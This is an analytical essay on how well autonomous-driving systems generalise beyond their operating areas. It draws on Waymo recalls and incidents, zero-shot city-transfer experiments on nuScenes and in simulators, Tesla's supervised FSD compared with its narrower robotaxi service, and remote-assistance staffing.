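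On balance, the city streets are not easy, and the cars seem to drive them much more safely than people do. This rules out the idea that Waymo succeeds only on quiet suburban roads, but its success could still depend on avoiding freeways, deep water or snow, which these averages leave out.

### Safer than which human?

All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes sense for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a benchmark based on good drivers could set a higher standard.

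In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. One way to judge the car is to ask whether a person could have braked faster once the child appeared. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains Koopman's stricter test, which compares the car with a careful driver. Such a driver would see double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children at drop-off time, and slow down before any child ran out. A robotaxi could react faster than any human and still fail this test because it was already going too fast when the child appeared.

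Waymo uses an attentive, sober driver as its standard in simulation, but it says nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel on real roads, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

### Failures that cause few crashes

Crash rates also omit problems that don't cause a collision. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymos waiting for remote staff blocked intersections across the city. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government.

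In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over how it handled police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. The recall appears to stem from this one collision, which would barely change a crash rate based on hundreds of millions of miles. But following an officer's directions matters whenever a traffic signal fails or the police close a road.

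The clearest example involves school buses, which American drivers must generally stop for when the red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In recall 25E084, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. The software was designed to avoid blocking buses and emergency vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how it predicted what others would do, the software began to classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. As in the flood and freeway recalls, the car could detect the hazard and still respond incorrectly. The error also appeared in places Waymo already served, so a software update can cause new failures even when the boundary hasn't moved.

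Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions when it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It had finished installing a fix by 17 November 2025. But *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 2025. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools had recorded 19 school bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

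The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if a car hit a child once in every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus, a terrible rate, 25 such passes would have a 98% chance of ending without a collision. So Atlanta's excellent injury record is compatible with its six school-bus violations.

In December 2025, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, was handling a related request to keep the cars off Austin's roads at certain times. Topka asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a software fix. As with the freeway withdrawal, keeping the cars off the road would protect people but would not show whether the software had improved.

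Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo found the first known case, in September 2025, through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it.

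## Experiments on driving in cities a model has not seen

Waymo's driverless record in Atlanta can't show how well the software drove there before any local preparation. Researchers can test how a driving model handles a new city directly, by training it on data from one city and counting its mistakes in another before anyone adjusts it. They call this zero-shot transfer because the model has had no training data from the new city. The models are small and the tests use recordings or simulators, but permits, depots and fleet size can't affect the results.

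### How the comparison works

If a model trained in Boston drives worse in Singapore, the city may be unfamiliar to it, or the streets may be harder for any model. To tell which, researchers need a second model that has also trained on Singapore. If that model does well there, the streets aren't the problem, and the gap between the two models measures how much worse a model drives when it hasn't trained on the city.

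Experiments on unseen cities usually pair Boston with Singapore because a public dataset, nuScenes, covers both. *SV-WAM* (2026) reports that the dataset holds 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, which comes to about 5.6 hours. Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, where lanes are often narrower.

A strict test also keeps the new city out of every earlier decision. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains driving software in two towns of the CARLA simulator and tests it in two others, without using those two to choose which version to test. Testing on a new dataset does not always mean testing in a new city. *SV-WAM* trains on the NAVSIM dataset and tests on nuScenes, but both include driving from Boston and Singapore.

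### What the scores measure

Trajectory error is the distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver actually took. The models usually plan three seconds ahead, with two points per second. If $\hat{p}_k$ is the planned position at point $k$ and $p_k$ is the human driver's position, the simplest version is

$$E = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \lVert \hat{p}_k - p_k \rVert$$

The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user. In simulators, researchers can also report a success rate, the share of trips in which the car reaches its goal in time.

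Small differences in how researchers average these scores can change them substantially. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive, a research model that turns camera images into a planned path. One table gives the model's error on nuScenes as 1.13 m and another as about 0.62 m, apparently because the first takes the error at the end of each stretch of path and the second averages along it. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

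Tests on nuScenes are open-loop. The model proposes a path from a recording, but the recorded car still follows the path its human driver took. A bad plan therefore doesn't affect the next frame, in which the human has kept the car in a sensible position. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move the car, so a small drift can lead to a harder situation.

Open-loop scores can make a poor driving model look good. AD-MLP plans from the car's own recent motion and uses no camera images. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han et al., 2025) lists its trajectory error on nuScenes as 0.66 m and its collision rate as 0.28%. Both are better than the 0.95 m and 0.45% listed for UniAD, a well-known model that uses cameras. Extrapolation scores well because a car usually continues much as it was going. In scenes where the car has to turn, AD-MLP's collision rate is 1.40%, three times UniAD's.

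### From Boston to Singapore

Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it on recordings from Boston and three districts of Singapore. They also let the model adapt while it processed the Singapore recordings.

| Place | Trajectory error | After adaptation | Collision rate | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
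| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The trajectory error in Singapore was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in Boston. The collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high, but that ratio is unreliable because the test set has only about 6,000 frames for both cities. At that size, a collision rate of 0.01% is less than one frame.

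A model trained on both cities has an error of about 0.62 m across the two together, but Fang and colleagues don't break this down by district. If the model does about as well in Boston as the Boston-only model, its error in Singapore must also be a little over 0.6 m. On that assumption, Singapore's streets aren't much harder in themselves, and most of the increase in error comes from unfamiliarity.

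The new city was also a bigger problem than artificial bad weather. The model trained on both cities had an error of 0.63 m with heavy fog added to the images and 0.85 m with artificial snow. But artificial snow only obscures the picture and doesn't make the road slippery or change how other people drive.

In Singapore scenes with close interactions between road users, the Boston-trained model's trajectory error was 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15%. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so the rate is probably based on a few frames. The result is still plausible, because in tight traffic a car can follow the human driver's path closely and still hit something.

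The adaptation method changes 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters. It uses two signals that don't require human labels: how confident the model is about the objects it detects, and whether the position it predicted a moment ago matches where the car is now. The method rejects any update that doesn't improve the match between predicted and actual position. In Singapore, it reversed 10% to 36% of the increase in trajectory error and 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions.

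The position signal would probably be less useful in a driverless car. A human drove the car in these recordings, so the check gives the model information about how a local person drives. A driverless car would be comparing its plan with its own driving, which could reinforce a mistake.

Closed-loop results give another reason for caution, although Fang and colleagues tested noisy images, not new cities. In the open-loop version, adaptation undid 45% of the increase in SparseDrive's collision rate. In the closed-loop version, a related model, SparseDriveV2, crashed on two of ten simulated routes with clean images. With noisy images, it crashed on eight, whether or not it was adapted.

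### From Singapore to Boston

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained only on Singapore with a model trained on both Singapore and Boston. Its benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, uses the Singapore scenes in nuScenes for training and tests the models in Boston. The planning experiments use UniAD.

| Task in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Change |
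|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (precision score) | 16.5 | 10.2 | −38% |
| Mapping the scene from above (overlap with the correct map) | 76.0 | 43.5 | −43% |
| Trajectory error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | +20% |
| Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | +18% |

Planning got only slightly worse even though perception got much worse. AD-MLP's results suggest that this is because open-loop planning scores barely depend on perception, although the planner may instead cope well with poor perception.

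Even the 20% increase in trajectory error may overstate the effect of an unfamiliar city. The model trained on both cities had 28,130 training samples, while the Singapore-only model had 12,435. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues used only Singapore's labelled data, and halving it raised the error by 13%, from 0.984 m to 1.116 m. Much of the gap could therefore come from having less training data rather than from the city being unfamiliar.

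The researchers also tried to close the gap with CityGen, an image generator that redraws Singapore scenes in Boston's style while keeping the roads and vehicles in place. Training first on these images closed 35% of the gap in trajectory error, 46% in detection and 23% in mapping. A city's appearance therefore matters, but more than half of each gap remained. The models couldn't learn Boston's road layout or how its drivers behave from the generated images.

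### A few minutes of local data

Yasarla and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm tested transfer in both directions and then trained the models on data from the new city. They used SparseDrive and another research model, VAD, with and without their own method, RoCA.

| Trajectory error | No local data | With local data | RoCA, no local data | RoCA, with local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.544 m | 0.791 m | 0.492 m |
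| SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m | 0.671 m | 0.886 m | 0.511 m |
| VAD, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m | 1.193 m | 1.178 m | 0.946 m |
| VAD, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m | 1.105 m | 1.006 m | 0.890 m |

Local data cut SparseDrive's error by 40% in Singapore and 34% in Boston. This supports the inference from Fang and colleagues' results that Singapore's streets were mainly unfamiliar to the model. The gain from local data depends on the model, since VAD's error fell by only about 4% in each city, although its collision rate in Singapore dropped from 0.430% to 0.263%.

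RoCA stores 7,168 reference situations, each paired with a path a human driver took. In a new scene, it finds the most similar references, predicts a path from them and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Researchers can then train on the local samples with the highest uncertainty.

Choosing training data by uncertainty greatly reduces how much labelled data a new city requires. For the move to Boston, 5% of the city's training data, chosen this way, gave 72% of the improvement from using all of it. With 15%, the error was 0.513 m, compared with 0.511 m for the full set. Singapore needed more data, with 5% giving 39% of the improvement and 15% giving 77%.

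At a sample rate of two frames per second, 5% of Boston's training data is about six and a half minutes of driving. Finding those minutes required searching the full set of recordings, so the method reduces labelling and training more than it reduces the driving needed to collect data.

These results fit the local adaptation reading well. The models' skills partly carried over, and a little local data closed much of the remaining gap. But a few minutes of ordinary driving are unlikely to include a flooded street or a lane coned off by a road crew, so the experiments can't show whether a model would learn to handle the rare situations that have troubled Waymo.

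### Practising in a city without driving there

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tried to avoid collecting local driving data altogether. Their method, NOMAD, has four parts:

1. **Imitation at home.** The model learns to copy human drivers from 3,200 nine-second recordings in Boston. Its input is the position of roads and vehicles, not camera images.
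2. **A simulator of the new city.** Software takes lane maps of Singapore, places cars on the lanes at plausible speeds and densities, and gives each a destination. This produces 25,600 starting scenes.
3. **Self-play.** Copies of the model drive all the moving cars at once. Each gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. **A penalty for drifting from the original.** The model loses points for driving very differently from the version that learned from Boston's drivers.

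The last two parts combine into one objective. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the adapted one, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{reward}}(\theta) - 0.08 \, \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \big]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently the two models choose actions in the same situation. It becomes large when the adapted model almost never takes an action that the original often takes. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, without keeping it close to how Boston's drivers behave, it reached its goals about 99% of the time but drove much less like a person.

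| Driver, tested in Singapore | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19% |
| Boston model, no adaptation | 42% |
| Model that imitated Singapore drivers | 55% |
| Recorded human paths, converted to the model's set of actions | 88% |
| NOMAD | 87–94% |

The Boston model succeeded on only 56% of trips in Boston and 42% in Singapore, a drop of 14 percentage points. NOMAD raised the Singapore rate to over 90%, a gain of about 50 points, so most of the improvement came from fixing weaknesses the model already had in Boston.

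Another comparison shows that the local map still mattered. Wang and colleagues gave the Boston model self-play on Boston's streets and then tested it in Singapore, where it did better than the unadapted model but much worse than NOMAD. Much of what the model learned by practising was specific to the streets where it practised, as the local adaptation reading predicts. If the competence reading were right, practice in either city would help about equally.

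Left-hand traffic accounted for little of the Boston model's difficulty in Singapore. When the researchers flipped the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right, the model's success rate rose only from 42% to 44%. Its most common failure was leaving the road, which happened on 36% of all trips, while collisions contributed to failure on 4%. NOMAD reduced both figures to below 1%. The small gain from flipping the map is a weak hint that Waymo's long preparation in Tokyo has more to do with the city's narrow streets than with left-hand traffic.

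Success is also a lenient measure. A car succeeds if it gets within two metres of its goal in nine seconds, and the definition doesn't exclude cars that hit something on the way. After adaptation, about 0.7% of trips both failed and involved a collision. A typical trip covers about 45 metres in a straight line, so that is roughly one collision every four miles, while human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between reported crashes. NOMAD shows that a model can adapt, but the adapted model is far from reliable enough to carry passengers.

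### What the need for a map implies

NOMAD replaces local driving data with a local map, which suits a robotaxi company that maps its cities anyway. The adaptation took 72 hours on one graphics processor, much less effort than sending a fleet to collect recordings. If this worked with a company's full system, the company would still need to adapt it to each city, but could do so quickly and cheaply.

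The experiment is closer to preparing for a geofenced service than to driving somewhere new. All the Singapore scenes come from one district, so the model practised on the same streets where the researchers tested it, but with different traffic. The researchers also used local recordings to estimate speeds and traffic density, although posted speed limits and traffic sensors could provide similar information.

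When a map leaves something out, the model may get no experience with it. The maps didn't mark kerbside parking, and adapted cars sometimes drove so cautiously past rows of parked vehicles that they ran out of time. Cars that started in unmapped parking lots drove erratically. Waymo's freeway failures involved a similar mismatch between the stored map and the road.

Lane maps also leave out local customs. The map of Pittsburgh, another of NOMAD's target cities, does not include the "Pittsburgh Left". Self-play may not teach the custom either, because the simulated cars learn from one another and not from local people. When the other cars followed recorded human paths, NOMAD's success rate fell but stayed well above that of the unadapted model. Part of the drop may have occurred because the recorded cars could not react.

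### Small datasets and large fleets

The datasets in these experiments are tiny by robotaxi companies' standards. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) trains on 10 hours of driving from NAVSIM, and on 70 hours in its larger version. If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, its fleet drives as many hours every 17 seconds as the whole nuScenes dataset contains.

The number of cities probably matters as much as the number of hours. A model trained only on Boston cannot learn which features of Boston's streets are universal and which are local, but training on fifteen cities gives it examples of how lane widths, junctions and driving habits vary. The academic experiments therefore probably overstate how badly a company's system would drive in a new city.

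Company research gives this argument some support. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report on scaling by Waymo, which funds Wang's research. The report found that models trained by imitation become robust only with much larger and more varied datasets. At small scales, their errors compound. Wang and colleagues also cite a 500-city tour by Wayve as evidence that a large model can drive without local data in cities similar enough to those it trained on, but still needs local demonstrations where traffic is distinctly different.

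However, scale may not be enough. The same paper cites UniTraj, a 2024 study in which leading models for predicting traffic struggled in new cities even after training on large datasets. Neither the Waymo report nor the Wayve tour measures how often a driverless car would crash in a city it had never seen.

If Wayve's experience also applies to Waymo, Waymo should need little local work to expand to another warm American city with wide streets, but still a lot to expand to Tokyo or London, even with a much larger fleet.

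## Wide domains with a human supervisor, narrow domains without one

Some driving software already works in most of the places that robotaxis leave out. Tesla's customers use its system on highways, on country roads and late at night, but a licensed driver has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. Tesla also runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in a handful of American cities. Because both services come from the same company, comparing them gives some idea of how removing the supervising driver affects the domain.

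### How far the supervised systems go

Tesla sells its supervised system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The name is misleading, and Tesla states in a footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the system needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Customers had driven more than six billion miles with it by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later it had 1.74 million active subscriptions. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people were using it in nine European Union countries and had driven over 160 million kilometres (100 million miles) there.

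Those European miles are evidence that the software can cope with unfamiliar signs and road layouts, but Tesla may have trained it on European driving before releasing it there, so they don't demonstrate zero-shot transfer.

Wayve's 500-city tour, which Wang and colleagues cite, is a better test of breadth. Suppose Wayve had picked the cities at random and its car had managed a basic supervised drive in every one. The formula for crash-free miles, applied to cities, would then give 95% confidence that the car would fail such a drive in fewer than 0.6% of similar cities. But 200 crash-free miles in each city, or 100,000 miles in total, would be too few to show that the car drives as safely as a human. They would show only that it crashes less than once every 33,000 miles, an upper limit about 16 times the human rate. Wayve's paid rides in London began with a licensed driver behind the wheel.

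The Chinese company DeepRoute.ai supplies carmakers with a driving assistant for city streets that also keeps the driver responsible. Its chief executive, Zhou Guang, argues that self-driving can't rely for long on prior information and hand-written rules, and that progress must come from better models. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) quotes him as ranking model ability first and operations second in the robotaxi business. His view is close to the competence reading, but results from a supervised assistant can't confirm it, because the driver corrects the software's mistakes.

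### What an intervention rate leaves out

Supervised systems are usually measured by the distance driven between interventions, the occasions when the driver takes over. Tesla's update reports subscriptions and miles but not interventions. Customers and reviewers can keep their own counts, but some count every takeover and others only those that seemed urgent, so their figures for the same software can differ widely.

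Suppose a supervised car needs one intervention every 3,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene about four times a year, and a passenger on a 20-mile trip would have a 0.7% chance of seeing an intervention. To both, the car would seem to drive itself. At the same rate, a driverless fleet covering 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would need about 1,300 interventions a week, with nobody at the wheel to make them.

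How many of those would be crashes depends on what the drivers were preventing. Let $m$ be the miles between interventions, $p$ the share of interventions that prevented a crash, and $c$ the rate of crashes that happened despite the supervisor. If the same software drove the same miles alone, its crash rate would be roughly

$$r = \frac{p}{m} + c$$

Leaving out $c$, the expected distance between crashes would be:

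| Miles between interventions | If 0.1% prevented a crash | If 1% did | If 10% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 30 million | 3 million | 300,000 |

Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. A system whose supervisor intervenes every 3,000 miles could therefore be several times safer than human drivers or many times more dangerous, depending on what percentage of those interventions prevented a crash, which a customer cannot measure. Matching Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles would be harder still, because at most one intervention in 500 could have prevented an injury crash.

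In Waymo's early Phoenix simulations, $p$ was below 0.1%, but the company's specialists were trained to take over early. A customer who trusts the car may wait longer, which would make interventions rarer and a larger share of them emergencies. The published distance between interventions would then increase even if the software had not improved.

Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. If someone turns it off before an icy bridge, the record excludes those miles and shows no intervention. A supervised system with a wide domain on paper can therefore still get part of its record from avoiding difficult conditions, with 1.74 million customers deciding where to use it instead of one operator.

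The remaining term, $c$, isn't zero. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, but the count includes both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 airbag crashes from January to September, 414 of them off the highway. Off-highway crashes had nearly tripled in a year, while subscriptions grew 67%. Customers' increased use of the system in cities may explain part of the rise. Cities accounted for 42% of FSD miles in October 2026, up from 36% eleven months earlier.

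Tesla says FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead disputes the company's method. Even if the figure is right, it describes the software and an attentive driver working together, and doesn't show how either would do alone.

### Tesla's robotaxis since June 2025

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to have 500 cars by the end of 2025, and in October the company expected to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas by then.

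Expansion went more slowly. The table combines Tesla's quarterly reports, including *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), with press accounts. The mileage for July and early September comes from *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), and the Houston details come from *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026).

| Date | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Austin opens, with a monitor in every car | About a dozen cars |
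| 22 January 2026 | First Austin rides without a monitor | — |
| April 2026 | Driverless rides begin in Dallas and Houston | About 25 square miles in Houston |
| Early June 2026 | Driverless area covers the whole Austin metropolitan area | About 20 driverless cars |
| July 2026 | Driverless rides begin in Miami, Orlando and Tampa | 380,000 driverless miles in total |
| 3 September 2026 | The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, joins the Austin service | Over 1 million miles |
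| End of September 2026 | — | Nearly 2 million miles |
| 26 October 2026 | Houston area extends to downtown and Bellaire | 34 driverless Model Ys in Houston |

Some monitors remained after January. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. 刘 reported in June that Tesla had withdrawn 158 cars with safety drivers from the San Francisco Bay Area, but Tesla's July update still listed a service there with safety drivers. Including the Bay Area, Tesla had service in seven metropolitan areas, six of them with driverless rides.

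By the end of September 2026, Tesla's customers had driven at least 3,000 supervised miles for every mile its robotaxis had driven without a human. The robotaxis' driverless total was about as far as Waymo's fleet drives without a human in half a week.

### Did the domain shrink?

Tesla's driverless robotaxis operate in a much narrower domain than FSD, the supervised system it sells to customers. Highways account for 58% of the miles that customers drive with FSD, but the Austin robotaxis still couldn't use them in September 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes a passenger who spent over an hour on a short trip for that reason.

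Tesla may have excluded freeways because it judged the risk at highway speeds too high for now, as Waymo did for years. Texas law doesn't explain the exclusion, because Waymo apparently added freeways to its Austin service during 2026.

The service also closed at night. In October 2026 Tesla moved closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Potter explains in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that cameras, the only sensors Tesla relies on, need light and contrast to separate an animal from the road. FSD has the same weakness when a customer uses it at midnight, but the driver is supposed to watch for animals. Because the robotaxi service had no driver to do this, Tesla limited its hours.

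This is unusually direct evidence of why a limit exists. Musk gave a technical reason for the closing time, and according to 刘 he also said Tesla was waiting for a new version of FSD before adding many more cars. Both statements count against the competence reading, at least for Tesla's software in 2026. They don't show that the car would hit animals often. One dead pet in a million miles would barely change a crash rate, but Musk has also told investors that a single injury would make headlines around the world and lead regulators to crack down on the company.

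Compared with the monitored service in Austin, the service area grew to cover the whole metropolitan area, while the number of driverless cars stayed at about 20. By then, Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos. A company can draw a wide boundary with little risk when few cars drive inside it, since 20 cars encounter few rare events in a week wherever they go.

The mapped area can also be larger than the area the service covers. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the creator of the website Robotaxi Tracker claimed the new Houston area included downtown spots where Tesla wouldn't take passengers. The app quoted him 40 minutes for a two-block trip. The area is shaped like a rocket as a joke about Houston's space industry, so its outline probably doesn't match the limits of the software.

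In June, Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) described problems with different causes. Long waits are to be expected with a tiny fleet. Wang Haojun, Pony.ai's finance chief, says that more cars in an area mean shorter waits and less empty driving. A ride that stalls halfway is better evidence of a problem with the driving.

Tesla's Bay Area service may have a driver because the law requires one. Tesla runs the service as supervised driving under a state passenger-carrier permit, and it had no permission to sell driverless rides in California. As with Wayve in London, the driver's presence therefore doesn't show whether the software still needs a driver.

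### Crashes with and without monitors

Motorhead's tally of federal reports lists 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. Monitors were on board for 19. The other 24 involved driverless cars: three a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September.

Tesla's own mileage suggests that its driverless cars crashed less often per mile as they drove more, although the newsletter concludes that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles. 苏 reports that total driverless mileage grew eightfold in the third quarter, which puts it at about 250,000 miles or slightly less at the end of June. The cars had crashed six times by then, about once every 40,000 miles, and they crashed 18 times in the next 1.75 million miles, or once every 97,000. With only six early crashes, luck could account for some of the improvement, but these figures don't suggest that the cars were getting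 worse.

Neither rate is comparable with the human figure, because the robotaxi reports include much smaller events. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes one in Dallas in September 2026, when a Model Y drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. This is probably the only injury crash in the driverless tally.

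One injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million, slightly lower than Waymo's. But with a single event, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million, and the top of that range is close to the human benchmark of 3.25 that Waymo uses in Austin. Tesla would need tens of millions of driverless miles before its injury rate could be usefully compared with Waymo's.

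The Cybercab adds little evidence so far. It had eight crashes in about its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but we can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles it drove.

Five of the 43 crashes happened while a person was driving the robotaxi remotely. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the remote driver took control. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no comparable case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, also notes a Tesla filing from that summer formally classed as a remote-operator collision.

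SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers the car, so the service can get through a situation the software can't handle. The trip then counts as driverless to the passenger, even though a human drove for a few hundred metres.

### How much help Waymo's cars get

After Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time (Waymo, 2026). They served 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

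The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They answer questions and suggest what to do, but they don't steer, brake or accelerate. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. The car can reject an agent's suggestion, and Waymo said it had never used remote driving on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

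That is one agent for every 43 cars. *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, from the advocacy site Human Progress, takes this ratio as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars before loosening the rule.

The arithmetic supports part of that argument. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drives. If the cars average 20 mph and each agent helps one car at a time, agents can attend to at most 6% of the driving time.

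But the staffing figure alone isn't enough to work out how often the cars request help. If agents spend a quarter of their shift on requests that take 30 seconds each, a car requests help about once every 11 miles, or once every 45 miles if each request takes two minutes. Rodney Brooks's belief that the cars need help every few miles would fit only if agents were almost always busy or handled most requests in a few seconds. Such short requests are possible if many of them are yes-or-no questions. And since hard situations take up only a small share of driving time, agents could be involved in most of them and still be idle for much of the day.

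Other companies disclosed little to settle the matter. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and found wide differences in operators' qualifications, response times and use of staff overseas. The office also holds that a car with nobody on board needs far stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a backup driver.

### Which rare situations remote help covers

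Remote help works best when the car can detect that it needs help and has time to wait for it. An object like the empty bag in SAE International's example delays the passenger by perhaps half a minute, even if the training data included nothing like it. A company with enough remote agents can serve streets with many such objects without training the software on each one.

Much of that benefit is lost at freeway speed, because a car can't wait in its lane for an answer. Zhou suggests that an operator has to separate problems that need a response within seconds from those that can wait minutes. A child running into the road fits neither group, because the car has to respond before any human could intervene.

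Remote help also fails when the car doesn't recognise the problem. The Waymos that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes needed advice before they entered, but software that misreads a closure doesn't request it. For the same reason, more agents wouldn't have stopped a car from pulling away from a stopped school bus too early. These failures led to several of Waymo's recalls, so remote help seems not to cover many of the rare situations that have caused the most trouble.

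Agents can also be overwhelmed when an event confuses many cars at once. If 500 cars asked for help together and each request took a minute, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all, and longer if they were also serving other cities. This is roughly what went wrong during San Francisco's power cut. Staffing that is ample on an average day can be far too low when a city most needs its intersections clear.

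Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the right question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. That is surely the right question for a passenger or a pedestrian, but it is less helpful for judging generalization. A company could enter a harder city and keep the same crash rate by doubling its requests for help, and outsiders would see only the crash rate.

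### Ability has travelled further than reliability

On the favourable interpretation, the supervised systems show that driving skill generalises across places. Customers use one such system across the United States and in nine European countries, so it can't depend on having memorised a few suburbs, and it doesn't need a company to choose its streets in advance. The robotaxi boundaries would then reflect the time it takes to prove reliability, and the cars' driving skill would already extend well past them.

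The other interpretation is that broad experience had not produced the reliability that driverless service needs. When Tesla removed the driver, it had billions of supervised miles to learn from, but it still left out highways and late nights and began with a handful of cars. If the system had been reliable enough, Tesla would have had a strong commercial reason to open far more of the country.

These interpretations are largely compatible. Wide supervised driving is good evidence that ability transfers between places, and Tesla's narrower driverless service suggests that reliability hasn't transferred everywhere. Neither record measures the gap between ability and reliability. Tesla could estimate it by simulating what its cars would have done without each human takeover, as Waymo did in Phoenix. It could then publish separate results for highways, darkness and bad weather.

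Tesla may soon have to reveal part of the answer. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars the following year. A customer's car has no depot to return to in a storm, and its owner will expect it to use the highway. The list of roads, hours and weather in which Tesla lets those owners stop watching will be more informative than the Houston map.
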